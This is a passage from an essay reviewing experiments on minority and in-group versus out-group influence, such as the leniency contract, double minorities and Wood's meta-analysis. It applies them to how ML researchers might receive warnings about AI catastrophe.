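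Pérez and Mugny tested the role of the principle in a 1986 experiment. Participants read a minority's message in favour of legal abortion and rated its five main arguments. Some rated how moral and responsible the arguments were, and others how tolerant and open to compromise. Those who rated tolerance became more liberal about contraception than those who rated morality, whether the minority was of their own sex or the opposite sex. Their views on abortion itself tended to change less. This supports the idea that influence reaches a new issue through a principle, although rating five arguments on tolerance might have led people to answer the next question more tolerantly without drawing any conclusion about the minority.

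The rival accounts differ most over what happens when people argue back. According to Crano, in-group dissenters have influence because people do not argue against them. Mugny and Pérez think rejecting a position can itself spread its influence, because people must understand it to refute it. They cite a 1944 study by Collier, in which American students who critically examined Nazi propaganda became less hostile to Nazi views.

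An experiment by Moscovici, Mugny and Pérez tested this more directly. Participants saw five statements about abortion, four of them from a minority's text. The experimenters told some participants that four of the five were not worth taking into account and asked them to write down which ones. Other participants read the minority's text without doing this exercise. At first, the participants who had rejected the statements were less favourable to both abortion and contraception than the others. Three weeks later they had moved towards the minority on both issues, more strongly on contraception.

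This result is a problem for the leniency contract because these participants had rejected the minority's arguments in writing, and the arguments still affected them. People may respond to some dissenters with leniency and to others with active denial, but then a minority can have hidden influence without leniency. Most of the delayed change disappeared when the experimenters reminded participants of their earlier rejection just before the second questionnaire, although rereading the minority's text partly restored it. Opponents who keep repeating that an argument is worthless may therefore be able to suppress its influence.

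Alvaro and Crano think one of their findings supports the leniency explanation. Their participants did not know that attitudes to gay soldiers and gun control were linked, so they could not have consciously worked out a principle linking the two. But Mugny and Pérez write that people most likely make this inference unconsciously. The finding would be better evidence for Crano if the two issues had no principle in common, though a general conservative outlook might well connect them.

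### When the in-group minority loses

The two sides also disagree about which minorities have hidden influence. Pérez and Mugny (1985), in *Categorizacion e influencia minoritaria*, predicted that a minority sharing no social category with its audience would have mainly indirect influence. They later developed their ideas into conflict elaboration theory. According to *Social Influence as a function of Numerical Status and Social Belonging*, that theory predicts hidden influence from out-group minorities, whereas self-categorization theory predicts it from in-group ones. Crano also predicts it from in-group minorities.

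Pérez and Mugny's 1987 study of Spanish schoolgirls, *Paradoxical effects of categorization in minority influence*, does not settle the matter. They varied the sex of the minority and told the girls that a majority of women or of men opposed its message. In Alvaro and Crano's summary, the minority of women had more influence on contraception and the minority of men had more influence on abortion. Elsewhere in the same article, however, Alvaro and Crano write that the out-group minority had little influence on either issue.

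In their own summary, Pérez and Mugny report less direct influence when an in-group majority opposed the minority, and indirect influence when the minority and majority belonged to different groups. The second condition covers a minority of men opposed by a majority of women as well as a minority of women opposed by a majority of men. On this reading, women had no general advantage as in-group members, because their influence on contraception depended on who opposed them. The design does not fit easily into Alvaro and Crano's theory, in which the majority is always the in-group.

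An earlier experiment by Pérez, described in the 1991 book, produced another pattern. Young women read a text supporting legal abortion from a minority of unstated sex, a minority of women or a minority of men. The minority of unstated sex changed the readers' views on contraception but not on abortion. The minority of women changed neither, and readers described it as rigid, extremist and self-interested. The minority of men strongly influenced views on abortion but had no particular influence on views on contraception.

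Mugny and Pérez, much like dissociation theory, attribute the women's failure to the readers' wish to distinguish themselves from the other women. They also suggest that readers may have deferred to men as people of higher status, in which case the men's success had little to do with being outsiders. It is still hard to see leniency in how these readers treated the women. A defender of the leniency contract could say that the subject threatened the group's identity, but nobody measured the threat.

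In another experiment, from 1986, Mugny and colleagues varied how socially damaging it was to agree with a minority that favoured abortion. They gave some students a supposed sociological finding that their school had much in common with this group, and asked them to choose the shared characteristics from a list. Some students read that the Catholic Church considered supporters of abortion immoral, irresponsible and selfish, while others read only a reminder that the Church opposed abortion. Among students not given the supposed finding, those who read the Church's harsher judgement showed more indirect influence than those who read the reminder. Students who read both the harsher judgement and the supposed finding moved away from the minority on both abortion and contraception. Dissociation theory predicts this pattern for a minority with a bad reputation.

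### Questions of taste and questions of fact

Alvaro and Crano accept that outsiders usually persuade less than insiders, but they think this depends on the question. On a subjective question, such as whether dogs spoil a walk, people expect outsiders to disagree and may even want them to. They don't need to resolve the disagreement, and dismissing it takes less effort.

An objective matter has a right answer that people can or must find. Alvaro and Crano argue that on such matters outsiders may lose their disadvantage and even have an edge, because they offer a check free of the biases group members share. If the walking club wants to know whether an old footbridge is safe, a passing engineer may be more useful than another member who has always crossed it. Alvaro and Crano advise out-group minorities to stress that their claim is factual and to keep the majority from treating it as a matter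 of opinion.

They also note that most research on minority influence through persuasive messages seems to have used subjective issues, usually without identifying them as subjective. If they are right, the literature exaggerates the disadvantage outsiders face in persuading people on questions of fact.

Some findings from judgement tasks are encouraging for outsiders. In a 1985 experiment by Mugny, 15- to 17-year-olds compared the lengths of bars after seeing wrong answers that supposedly came from other young people. When the others were supposedly their own age or older, a third of participants carried the same error over to new comparisons, which is a form of indirect influence. When the others were supposedly younger, 46% did so, although participants had reason to think that younger children were worse at the task. In Abrams and colleagues' line experiment, participants also followed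 the out-group students more in private than in public.

Barnum and Markovsky's colour-pattern task also had a right answer, but the in-group partner still had more influence. Presenting a question as factual may help an outsider but hurt a minority. In Mugny's line task, the minority lost its hidden influence once people expected optical illusions. An outsider whose view is also rare faces both effects.

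### Tests by other researchers

Crano and his co-authors ran all the experiments that Jung and Bramson cite in support of the leniency contract, and Jung worked at Crano's university. Researchers elsewhere have mostly tested the broader idea that in-group minorities have more influence than out-group ones.

In *The effects of ingroup-outgroup membership on minority influence*, Martin (1992) divided people into groups on a trivial basis and found that an in-group minority had significantly more influence than an out-group one. In a second experiment he also varied the groups' images, and the in-group minority had the most influence when the in-group had a good image and the out-group a bad one. These results support an in-group advantage, but they fit the leniency contract less well than they might seem to, because members of a trivial group have little cohesion to protect and so little reason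 to make the bargain the contract describes. David and Turner found that in-group minorities had a delayed influence, which also fits Crano's predictions, though David and Turner explained it by perceived similarity.

*No guts, no glory* (2006) reports experiments on minorities that faced harassment for their views. In the second study, in-group and out-group minorities were almost equally persuasive. But harassed minorities were more persuasive on several measures than a comparison group in which everybody argued for an acquittal. This suggests that dissenters do not always need gentle treatment to have influence.

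*The effects of categorically based expectations on minority influence* reports two studies, one using written scenarios and one using simulated work teams of two in-group members and one out-group member. People responded most favourably when the dissenter was from the out-group. The findings suggest that out-group dissenters may have more influence than in-group ones when diverse groups make decisions. People who have to reach a decision together may find it harder to be polite to a colleague while leaving the disagreement unresolved.

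Researchers could also test the contract by checking whether people who refuse to change on the original issue really have not changed. Nearly all the evidence comes from participants' reports of their own attitudes. Implicit measures instead infer liking from how quickly people react to words or pictures connected with a topic. Dickel (2012), in *Attitudes in Context*, observed that researchers on minority influence had largely ignored such measures, and named a 2011 study by Mucchi-Faina, Pacilli and Pagliaro as an exception.

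Dickel and her co-authors propose that a message automatically changes how people evaluate both the original issue and related ones. When people think further, they may reject the change on the original issue but let the related change stand. They may also hide their agreement with a minority for fear that their group will exclude them, so part of the group's apparent refusal to change may be unwillingness to admit that it has changed. If this is right, implicit measures should detect a change on the original issue that questionnaires miss, and that change should account for the change on related issues.

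This would be a useful test, but implicit measures do not directly reveal a person's true opinion. Dickel cites a 2004 study by Barden and colleagues in which the results of both implicit and ordinary measures depended on the setting. Participants evaluated Black people most positively against a basketball court background and Asian people most positively in a classroom.

### Warnings from inside machine learning

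The experiments on the leniency contract tested students on issues such as gun control, so applying it to ML researchers is an inference. If it does apply, researchers would at first invite Bengio to speak, raise few objections and leave with the same estimate of the danger as before. A full lecture hall would therefore be poor evidence that he had persuaded them. A survey a week later might also miss his influence, because their views might change first on a related question, such as whether outside experts should test AI models before companies release them. Their views on catastrophe might change much later, if the arguments were strong.

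It is hard to know in advance which questions are related. Mugny and Pérez would look for a shared principle, perhaps that developers should have to show that a technology is safe. A researcher could apply this principle to medical software while still dismissing the risk of extinction. Crano would survey researchers to see which of their attitudes go together, and the results could be as unexpected as the link between attitudes toward gay soldiers and gun control.

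But the claim that "our field may cause a catastrophe" may breach the contract's condition that dissent not threaten the group, and much may depend on the remedy proposed. A researcher who wants more work on safety would leave the field intact, and may even bring it more funding. A researcher who wants the field to stop building more capable systems is asking colleagues to give up much of the work that makes them ML researchers. Even if both give the same estimate of the risk, the theory predicts that colleagues will listen more courteously to the one who asks only for more safety work.

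A hostile reception would not prove that the field felt threatened, because critics may think the warning is false. Researchers could test whether threat contributes to hostility by asking some ML researchers how much different warnings threaten their field, then observing how others in the field respond to each one.

The distinction between fact and taste applies to both insiders and outsiders. Whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe has a right answer, but nobody can check it in advance. How much risk is acceptable is a question of values. ML researchers who treat the danger as a factual question might value Yudkowsky's view as a check on assumptions they share with their colleagues. Those who regard every estimate as guesswork can dismiss his as what they would expect a rationalist to say. Alvaro and Crano's advice to outsiders would favour testable claims, such as predictions about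 how a particular system will behave.

The contract explains little about legislators or voters who have never considered the question, because they are still forming an opinion and many of them do not belong to the group whose harmony the contract is supposed to protect.

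## Dissenters who differ from the audience in both opinion and identity

The leniency contract describes how a group treats a dissenter who belongs to it. A rationalist who warns ML researchers about catastrophe differs from them in both opinion and group membership. Social psychologists call such a person a double minority, and they call a dissenter who differs from the audience only in opinion a single minority.

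Suppose most people in a village are Christians who oppose a plan to build a mosque. A Christian who supports the plan is a single minority, and a Muslim who supports it is a double minority. Even if the two make the same arguments, the villagers can dismiss the Muslim's as self-interested.

Alvaro and Crano credit the idea to research by Anne Maass and Russell Clark, including a 1982 paper with Haberkorn. They add that double minorities typically differ from the majority in a feature it regards as deviant or outside the norm, such as ethnicity or sexual preference. The Muslim villager belongs to another religious group, his neighbours may look down on that group, and he stands to gain from the plan. Any of these could explain why he persuades fewer people than the Christian does.

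### Attributed self-interest

The explanation from self-interest draws on the American social psychologist Harold Kelley's discounting principle, that people give less weight to one possible cause of someone's behaviour when they can see another. The Muslim villager may support the mosque because the case for it is good, but he may also want somewhere to pray, or feel that his community expects him to support it. The neighbours therefore learn little about the plan's merits from his support. The Christian has no such motive, so the neighbours are more likely to wonder whether he has a point.

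This is a reasonable judgement about the speaker, but it becomes a mistake if the neighbours also ignore his evidence, because his wish for a mosque has no bearing on whether his traffic figures are right. The explanation therefore works only if people stop thinking once they have found a motive. A 1980 study by Mugny and Papastamou, which Butera and colleagues cite, offers some support for this. Uncompromising minorities lost influence when the disagreement was especially obvious and people could attribute the minority's inflexibility to its members' psychological traits. However, the study concerned personality rather than self-interest.

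Clark and Maass (1988), in *Social categorization in minority influence*, compared in-group and out-group minorities in three experiments on the subject of homosexuality. Participants either talked with the minority in a small group or read the views of a minority and a majority at the same time. In-group minorities had more influence under both procedures. Participants' sense of which way public opinion was moving was unrelated to how much the minority influenced them.

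Clark and Maass concluded that their results supported social identity theory and contradicted Kelley. Kelley's principle does not favour in-group speakers in general, because under its second half, called augmenting, people give a speaker extra credit for taking a position despite a reason not to. A gay speaker should therefore lose credit for supporting gay rights and gain it for opposing them. One would expect a general advantage for in-group speakers if membership mattered more than apparent motives. Their study of abortion from the same year, *The role of social categorization and perceived source credibility in minority influence*, points the same way, since out-group minorities failed to persuade people privately whichever side they took.

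This is good evidence that self-interest isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that out-group membership alone is responsible. Many people in the 1980s openly disapproved of gay people, so participants may have resisted the out-group because of its reputation.

### Stigma without self-interest

Stigma can change people's attitudes even when nobody is trying to persuade them. In the second of two studies in *Self definition defensive processing and influence* (Wood, Pool and colleagues, 1996), participants learned that a minority group held an attitude similar to their own. Those who defined themselves partly by being unlike that group then moved away from the attitude.

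Discounting cannot easily explain this. Suppose a man favours a new bus lane and finds out that a group he despises favours it too. If he suspects the group of selfish motives, he learns nothing new about bus lanes and should keep his opinion. Participants moved somewhat away from their original opinions. Wood and colleagues attribute the shifts to how participants interpreted the issue, which suggests that they had come to see it differently and were not merely hiding their agreement.

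The effect of stigma depends on the type of stigma. *The Persuasive Appeal of Stigma* reports studies of conversations between Black and White Americans in which stigmatized speakers were more persuasive, even on topics unrelated to race and even when researchers measured listeners' private attitudes after the speaker had left. The paper links this to listeners' greater concern about the impression they were making. A rationalist would probably not have the same advantage, because few ML researchers worry about seeming prejudiced against rationalists. Stigma may also affect open agreement more than hidden influence, as discussed with the pooled studies in the next section.

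### Category without stigma or self-interest

Robin Martin's experiments in British secondary schools come closest to isolating the effect of the dissenter's social category. Mugny and Pérez describe three of them. Pupils could leave school at 16 or stay on, and Martin asked 14- and 15-year-olds how large a grant those who stayed on should receive. A few weeks later, each pupil read a text, supposedly backed by less than 10% of the population, that proposed nearly twice the amount the pupil had named. Martin measured influence as the change in the pupil's answer.

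Martin varied the source of the text in three experiments. In the first, it came from the pupil's own school or from another school with a bad reputation, and in the second, from people of the same or the opposite sex. In the third, he told pupils that their guesses about local school numbers made them "underestimators" or "overestimators", labels he had assigned at random. When pupils expected others to see their answers, the in-group source generally had more influence in all three.

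A larger grant would have helped pupils of either school and either sex, so differences in self-interest probably don't explain the in-group advantage. The random labels also had no reputation. Some of the advantage must therefore come from the category, or from what pupils inferred from it.

Martin (1988), in *Minority influence and 'trivial' social categorization*, found that in-group minorities had more public influence when participants also believed that they were similar to their in-group. When the label implied no similarity, the advantage disappeared. This fits self-categorization theory and suggests that a shared label may have little effect if people don't infer similarity from it.

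The advantage also depends on who will see the answer. Martin (1988), in *Minority influence and social categorization*, found that in-group minorities had more influence in public, but out-group minorities had as much or more in private. Clark and Maass, however, found that out-group minorities had no private influence on abortion. The studies differ in topic and participants, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that belonging to a different category mainly reduces open support for an outsider, and that people stop considering the argument in private only when something else is also present. That other factor is probably stigma rather than self-interest, since Clark and Maass's evidence counts against self-interest.

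A dissenter's social category may not matter when it has nothing to do with the question. Russ (1987), in *Active Minorities and Social Influence*, put 110 American students into 24 mock juries, each with one confederate. The jurors had to decide how much to award a washing-machine repairman for pain and suffering after an accident in a customer's house. Russ kept only students who initially wanted to give at least $9,000. The confederate, a man in some juries and a woman in others, argued for $3,000 or $7,000 and later raised the figure by $1,000.

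Male and female confederates had equal influence, although jurors of both sexes thought the women had less. Arbuthnot and Wayner also found equal influence in 1982, using the same case. A juror's sex gave them no stake in the repairman's claim, whereas it did matter in Pérez and Mugny's experiments on abortion. Russ's result is weaker than it looks as a test of double minorities. The juries were mixed, so a female confederate was an outsider only to the men. There were also no juries without a confederate, so the fall in the average award from $21,636 to $17,177 may partly reflect jurors with high initial figures moving back towards the average.

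Single minorities, who differ from the audience only in opinion, can also fail to influence it. Russ describes an earlier study of the same case by Nemeth and Wachtler (1974), in which all the participants and confederates were men. The confederate argued for $3,000 when the others' average was $14,670, and one participant offered to break his leg to show him how much it would hurt. The confederate had influence only if he had chosen the seat at the head of the table.

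### Rationalists and effective altruists addressing ML researchers

Yudkowsky is a double minority to ML researchers who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. If their reaction depends on his category, they will find his disagreement unsurprising and may be reluctant to agree with him in front of colleagues. Martin's results suggest that some would still consider his argument in private. A rationalist who writes code and reads the same papers might also seem similar enough to avoid some of the disadvantage. Unsurprising disagreement can even help, as it did in *The effects of categorically based expectations on minority influence*, whether or not the category was relevant to the task.

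Self-interest works differently here than in the village. If the warning is true, everyone gains from heeding it, including the ML researchers. The speaker in particular gains money for safety organisations, jobs in them and standing in his movement. Loyalty may be a more plausible suspicion than self-interest, since belief in AI risk is common in both movements and a listener can attribute the speaker's opinion to his friends' influence.

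How fair that is depends on whether the belief or the membership came first. Yudkowsky's worry preceded the rationalist movement, so the movement cannot have caused it. An effective altruist who joined to fight global poverty and later took up AI may have been swayed by the people around her, or she may have met good arguments there that she would not have heard elsewhere. A listener can't tell which from her membership alone.

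Loyalty also affects how much weight a group's agreement carries. Butera and colleagues describe research on why agreement among many people seems to be evidence that they are right. It seems so as long as they appear to have reached their views independently, because personal bias is then a less likely explanation. By this reasoning, a letter with 100 signatures from one close community is weaker evidence than one with 100 signatures from strangers. The same objection applies to ML researchers who share a laboratory or an employer.

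The audience's own interests also affect how it responds to dissent. In two experiments by Martin and Hewstone (2003), also covered in Butera and colleagues' review, participants thought harder about a majority's message when it argued for something that would harm them personally, such as the introduction of a single European currency. They thought harder about a minority's message when it argued for something that would not, such as legalising voluntary euthanasia. Halting the development of more capable AI would end many ML researchers' work, so they might give a call to do so less thought when it comes from a minority, even a minority of colleagues.

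Any stigma attached to effective altruists would depend on the movement's reputation at the time. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been one of the movement's best-known donors. If stigma matters, effective altruists should have become less persuasive to ML researchers after the collapse, even with the same arguments. This effect would be hard to isolate because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, which changed how many people thought about AI.

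### ML researchers with ties to effective altruism

Some speakers, such as Stuart Russell, have links to both camps. The experiments above compared speakers from one group with speakers from another, so applying their results to a mixed case like his is an inference.

If a dissenter's influence depends on how the audience categorises her, it should vary with which of her memberships they have in mind. The same researcher could count as a colleague during a talk on optimisation and as an effective altruist once the host mentions her donations. Being partly an insider may not help her. Mugny and Pérez note that people exaggerate the differences between groups most for individuals near the boundary, as if to avoid letting the wrong people in. Colleagues who want to keep the two groups apart might therefore classify her more strictly than someone who clearly belongs to one of them.

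Stigma could leave her worse off than a complete outsider, as dissociation theory predicts for disreputable minorities within the listener's own group. Even colleagues who already share her concern might back away from it, as Wood and colleagues' participants did, if they dislike effective altruism and learn that she is part of it.

Under the self-interest explanation, whether a dissenter stands to gain matters more than which group she belongs to. An ML researcher who gives to malaria charities through an effective altruist organisation has no financial stake in warnings about AI. Another researcher may have no connection to the movement but run a laboratory that depends on AI safety grants. Colleagues should discount the second researcher's warning more than the first's, particularly if she became worried only after the grants arrived. Consistent listeners would also discount reassurance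 from researchers whose salaries depend on building AI.

Psychologists could test these explanations by giving ML researchers the same warning with one of the two researchers' biographies attached, or with a biography that mentions neither tie, and asking for their views both anonymously and in front of colleagues. If the grant holder lost influence, that would support the self-interest explanation. If the malaria donor lost influence mainly among people who had said beforehand that they disliked effective altruism, stigma would be the better explanation. If she lost it even among people with no opinion of the movement, and mostly when colleagues were watching, her out-group membership itself would be the likelier cause.

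## How large the in-group advantage is when studies are pooled

Without such a test, any estimate of how much a dissenter's group membership matters has to come from older laboratory work. Single experiments disagree, so it makes sense to pool them, as Wendy Wood and her colleagues did in their 1994 meta-analysis of 97 experiments on minority influence. Their results show fairly clearly when minorities have influence, but much less clearly whether the minority's group matters.

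### Public, private and indirect measures

In some of the 97 experiments, participants gave their views where the minority could see them, and in others they answered in private. Some participants were asked about the issue the minority had raised, and others were asked a question whose link to the message was hard to notice. Wood and colleagues compared the answers with those of people who had heard no message, and also compared minorities with majorities.

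| Measure | What participants do | Influence of minorities | Compared with majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Give their view on the minority's issue to the minority | Small to moderate | Weaker |
| Direct private | Give their view on the same issue in private | Small to moderate | Weaker |
| Indirect private | Answer a question that they don't connect with the message | Significantly greater | No different |

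The indirect measures cover more than the indirect influence that Crano studied. In Wood and colleagues' example, a minority argues that corporations are mainly responsible for pollution, and an indirect measure could ask whether individuals are. A participant who says no has moved toward the minority's position on its own issue, perhaps without noticing. So the stronger result on indirect measures does not show that dissenters usually change people's views on other topics more than on the topic they argue about.

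Moscovici expected minorities to have more hidden influence than majorities. Across the 97 experiments, the two had equal hidden influence, although Wood and colleagues found that minorities had more under certain conditions.

In her 2000 review, Wood writes that privacy alone made little difference to how much influence minorities had. She concludes that people resist minorities partly because they don't want to see themselves as siding with a deviant group, even if nobody else finds out. She cites a similar result for majorities from a 1996 meta-analysis by Bond and Smith, in which studies modelled on Asch's line task showed no more conformity in public than in private.

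These averages do not fit well with the experiments in which Abrams and Martin found that outsiders mainly lose open support. But the averages combine in-group and out-group sources, so opposite patterns for the two could cancel out.

Agreement that begins as politeness can also last. Wood describes a 1998 experiment by Lundgren and Prislin in which some people wanted to make a good impression on a discussion partner. They chose to read arguments on the partner's side and still held the partner's view when they later answered in private. Some colleagues who at first agree with an in-group dissenter out of courtesy may likewise end up persuaded.

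### What the pooled results leave open

Wood and colleagues' 1996 summary of the meta-analysis describes minority influence in words, without figures. Psychologists commonly call an effect size *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. By that convention, a minority's message moved people by roughly a fifth to a half of a standard deviation on the issue it addressed.

The summary also gives no separate results for in-group and out-group minorities, and the overall average only loosely limits the gap between them. Suppose the average influence was 0.35, with half of the experiments using in-group minorities and half using out-group ones. If the out-group minorities had no influence, the in-group minorities must have averaged 0.7, a large advantage. If the out-group minorities averaged 0.2, the in-group minorities averaged 0.5, and the gap was only 0.3.

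Bond and Smith found that people conformed more when the majority did not consist of out-group members. This supports an in-group advantage, but the finding concerns conformity to a majority, and dissenters are in the minority.

### Unusual groups and plain percentages

Wood and colleagues compared minorities by how the experimenters had described them, which was the closest they came to comparing in-group and out-group sources. When the minority was described as an unusual social group, such as gay college students or an international feminist group that organised marches, participants agreed with it less on direct measures than on indirect ones. When it was described only as a percentage, such as the 18% of the population who held a certain view, they agreed with it about equally on both kinds of measure.

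Wood and colleagues infer that people withhold direct agreement from a minority because of its deviant identity, not its small size. The distinction is useful because early researchers conflated these two meanings of "minority". It also fits the idea that a double minority loses influence because of stigma.

But nobody randomly assigned the 97 experiments to one kind of minority or the other. Experimenters who chose a feminist group probably also chose a subject feminists are known to campaign on, so participants could have suspected self-interest or already disliked the argument. A gay student is also a fellow student to the participants, so "unusual group" and "out-group" are not quite the same.

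The distinction could still matter for warnings about AI. A survey reporting what share of ML researchers fear a catastrophe presents a minority as a percentage, while an open letter from effective altruists presents one as a social group with a reputation. If the finding carries over, readers should agree more openly with the survey, even if the claim is the same. But ML researchers are insiders, so a fair test would also need a survey of outsiders.

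The meta-analysis also showed that minorities had more influence when people perceived them as especially consistent. An experiment by Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki (1974), which Butera and colleagues describe, suggests that repetition is not enough. Participants looked at bright and dim blue slides, and could name more than one colour for each. Some confederates called every slide green. Others followed a pattern, for example by calling the bright slides green and the dim ones green-blue. Participants gave more green answers themselves when the confederates followed a pattern, and thought those confederates were more confident.

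Outsiders can be consistent too. Yudkowsky has made the same case for about two decades, and that consistency should help him. But Butera and colleagues cite a 1979 study by Wolf in which consistent dissenters had less influence in cohesive groups, especially if the group could easily reject them. Persistence may therefore harm a dissenter inside a close-knit field in a way that it doesn't harm an outsider.

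### The pull of one's own group

Wood and colleagues tested their explanation in two experiments at Texas A&M University, published in 1996. The first measured how strongly people are drawn towards a group they value. American students read about a survey that had supposedly found their fellow students on the opposite side of an issue from most participants. For example, the survey supposedly showed strong agreement that "sex of employees should be considered in promotion", which students in an earlier sample had strongly opposed. Some participants read that the people surveyed were American students, who made up 87% of the student body, while others read that they were foreign students.

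Participants then gave their own opinion and said how they understood the statement, half in that order and half in the reverse order. They also rated how much being an "Aggie", as the university's students call themselves, was part of who they were.

Students who identified strongly with the Aggies tended to reinterpret the statement to mean that employers should promote the best person unless a job needs physical strength, which made the majority's position easier to accept. Their interpretations averaged about 7.6 on a nine-point scale, against about 4.3 among students who cared little about being Aggies. The first group's opinions moved clearly towards the majority only if they had explained the statement first.

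The majority noticeably influenced only the students who valued belonging to the same university, and only after the questionnaire had prompted them to think of another meaning. If ML researchers are similar, a colleague's warning will matter most to those who take pride in the field, and it may help to offer them an interpretation of "AI risk" they can accept.

The evidence is thin, though. Wood and colleagues analysed only 90 of their 198 students. They dropped ten for not paying attention and 98 whose ties to the Aggies were middling, although they report similar results when they treated identification as a continuous scale. The remaining students were split into eight conditions of 6 to 16 people. The test combining source, strength of identification and question order fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

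### The push away from a disliked group

In the second experiment, people moved away from an opinion of their own after learning that a disliked group shared it. Some students read that the Ku Klux Klan agreed that anyone in the US who is willing and able to work hard has a good chance of succeeding. Others read that the Radical Lesbian Feminists opposed considering sex in promotion decisions. Most students already held the view attributed to the group.

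Wood and colleagues analysed 122 of 170 participants, again leaving out those with middling feelings about the group. Students who defined themselves against the group and explained the statement before giving their opinion moved an average of 1.42 points away from it on an 11-point scale. Students with the same feelings who gave their opinion first hardly moved (0.07 points).

An ML researcher might react similarly. Suppose she has always said that AI is dangerous, meaning that governments and criminals will misuse it. If she learns that effective altruists also say "AI is dangerous," she might start to take the phrase as a claim about human extinction and stop agreeing with it.

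This experiment has more serious problems than its main result suggests. Even students who were indifferent to the groups moved 0.82 points when they explained the statement first, so part of the shift came from thinking about what the words meant. The difference between 0.82 and 1.42 was not statistically reliable. The movement also came almost entirely from the half of the study about feminists, where students moved an average of 1.41 points away from the group. They did not move away from the Klan. When Wood and colleagues looked at final opinions instead of changes, students who were indifferent to the Klan ended up further from it than those who defined themselves against it, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

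Both experiments give a rough estimate of how much people's feelings about a group matter. Among participants who had explained the statement first, Wood and colleagues compared those who cared about the group with those who didn't. The effect size was 0.50 for moving toward a valued majority and 0.25 for moving away from a disliked minority. With about 30 people in each condition of the second experiment, the margin of error around 0.25 runs from roughly -0.25 to 0.75, so participants may not have moved away from the minority at all.

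Wood and colleagues suggest that people usually think more about groups they belong to than about other groups, except when groups are in open conflict. Being an insider may therefore help a dissenter more than being an outsider hurts one. Hostility between ML researchers and the outside safety community would increase the outsider's disadvantage.

They also describe ways a disliked minority could have influence despite this resistance. People may remember an argument but forget who made it. An extreme group may also make moderate positions look more acceptable, as they suggest the Black Panthers may have done for civil rights in the 1960s. On that view, stark warnings from rationalists would make a moderately worried ML researcher's position look more acceptable. The meta-contrast ratio predicts the opposite, and neither experiment tested this.

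### Groups that have to reach a decision

The clearest contrary evidence is *The effects of categorically based expectations on minority influence*, research on work teams by the organisational psychologist Katherine Phillips, which found an advantage for out-group dissenters.

Phillips's explanation, like self-categorization theory, starts from the expectation that similar people will agree. Phillips and Loyd (2006), in *When surface and deep-level diversity collide*, report that participants in the earlier research felt more surprise and irritation when they disagreed with someone from their own category. Turner argued that this surprise makes people doubt their own view, while Phillips argued that it distracts them because they start to think about repairing the relationship. In her account, everyone finds disagreement from an outsider normal and can get on with the task.

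Work by Phillips and others in 2004 gives some support to this account. When one member of a group had information the others lacked, the group discussed it more thoroughly and performed better if that member was a stranger or came from another social group than if the member was one of their own.

Phillips and Loyd studied the dissenter's side by asking 112 first-year business students to imagine writing a business plan in a team of three and disagreeing with both teammates about which market to target. Both teammates were also business students for 59 of them, while one was a medical student for the other 53. The students expected a mixed team to be more accepting. In a second study, which grouped people by where they were from, mixed groups were more engaged with the task, and their dissenters voiced their views with more persistence and confidence, even though the outsider did not share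 the dissenter's opinion.

A research team or company board that includes someone from outside machine learning may therefore hear more from its own worried members, whether or not the outsider is persuasive. However, these teams had only three members, who mostly faced practical questions with no strong feelings attached, such as choosing a market, which does not threaten anyone's profession.

The second harassment study in *No guts, no glory* also showed no in-group advantage, and neither did the interracial conversations in *The Persuasive Appeal of Stigma*.

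### Small samples and unpublished studies

Most of the experiments on in-group and out-group dissenters are too small to reliably detect a modest difference. If the true in-group advantage were 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment would need about 175 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The experiments by Barnum and Markovsky and by Abrams and colleagues had far fewer.

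Small samples also distort the size of reported effects. With 25 people in each group, a difference is usually statistically significant only if it is at least 0.57. If the true advantage is again 0.3 and journals prefer significant results, readers will mostly see studies in which chance roughly doubled the effect. A meta-analysis that averages these published results will also be inflated.

This bias could also favour outsiders, because a surprising result in which they had more influence would appeal to a journal too. Selective publication could therefore exaggerate effects in both directions and make the findings look more contradictory than the true effects are. The number of possible outcomes makes this worse. An experimenter can measure influence in eight ways, by combining public or private, direct or indirect, and immediate or delayed measures. If group membership had no effect and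 the eight results were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant is about a third. The results are usually related, so the real chance is lower, but it is still well above the 5% that researchers normally accept.

Researchers can guard against this by preregistering their work, which means publicly recording the hypothesis and analysis before collecting data. The 97 experiments date from before psychologists adopted this practice. In 2015 a large group of researchers reported that when they repeated 100 published psychology studies, the effects were on average about half as large as in the originals. Experiments on minority influence may not hold up any better.

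The meta-analysis also leaves out more than half of the studies that Prislin counted, many of which appeared too late for Wood and colleagues to include. Climate communication researchers have since run larger experiments that vary the messenger, but these seldom involve a dissenter arguing with her own group.

Pooling studies also cannot separate the effect of shared group membership from that of apparent competence. Barnum and Markovsky cite experiments from 2000 and 2003 in which status and group membership jointly affected influence, so part of any pooled in-group advantage may come from a preference for people who seem to know more.

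### Whether "far more" is justified

"Far more" should mean at least a large effect, of about 0.8. With an advantage that large, a randomly chosen person who heard the insider would end up closer to the speaker's view than a randomly chosen person who heard the outsider about 71% of the time. This would happen about 58% of the time with an advantage of 0.3, and half the time with no advantage.

In-group dissenters probably have more direct influence than out-group dissenters, but "far more" is not justified. Barnum and Markovsky's moderate effect of about 0.6 comes from a small study with many exclusions, *No guts, no glory* reports almost no effect, and Wood and colleagues' comparisons lie between the two. An average between 0.2 and 0.5 seems a reasonable guess, though the true figure could easily be lower after accounting for unpublished studies. An advantage of that size would still matter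 to anyone trying to reach thousands of ML researchers.

The gap could be much larger when the audience actively dislikes the outsider's group, because the insider then draws people toward a view while the outsider drives them away from it. David and Turner's results show how this could happen, although their insiders and outsiders also made different arguments.

For indirect influence, the evidence does not settle whether in-group or out-group minorities have the advantage. Alvaro and Crano found an advantage for in-group minorities, Pérez and Mugny found one for each side in different experiments, and Wood and colleagues found that minorities in general have the most influence when people don't notice that they are agreeing with them. The evidence for delayed influence from in-group minorities comes from a handful of studies, mainly David and Turner's. Phillips's results suggest that an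 outsider may be the better dissenter in small groups that have to make a decision together.

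## Why criticism from outsiders meets more resistance

Anyone who warns that AI could cause a catastrophe is also criticising the people who build it. Experiments on minority influence mostly concern issues such as abortion or the size of a grant, on which dissenters can disagree with an audience without finding fault with it. Psychologists study criticism of the audience's own group separately, and in that research insiders have a more consistent advantage. People take criticism of their group worse from an outsider than from a member, a finding called the intergroup sensitivity effect. If a teacher complains that schools neglect poor children, her colleagues may assume that she wants better schools, but they may hear the same complaint from a property developer as an attack on teachers.

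### The same criticism from a member and an outsider

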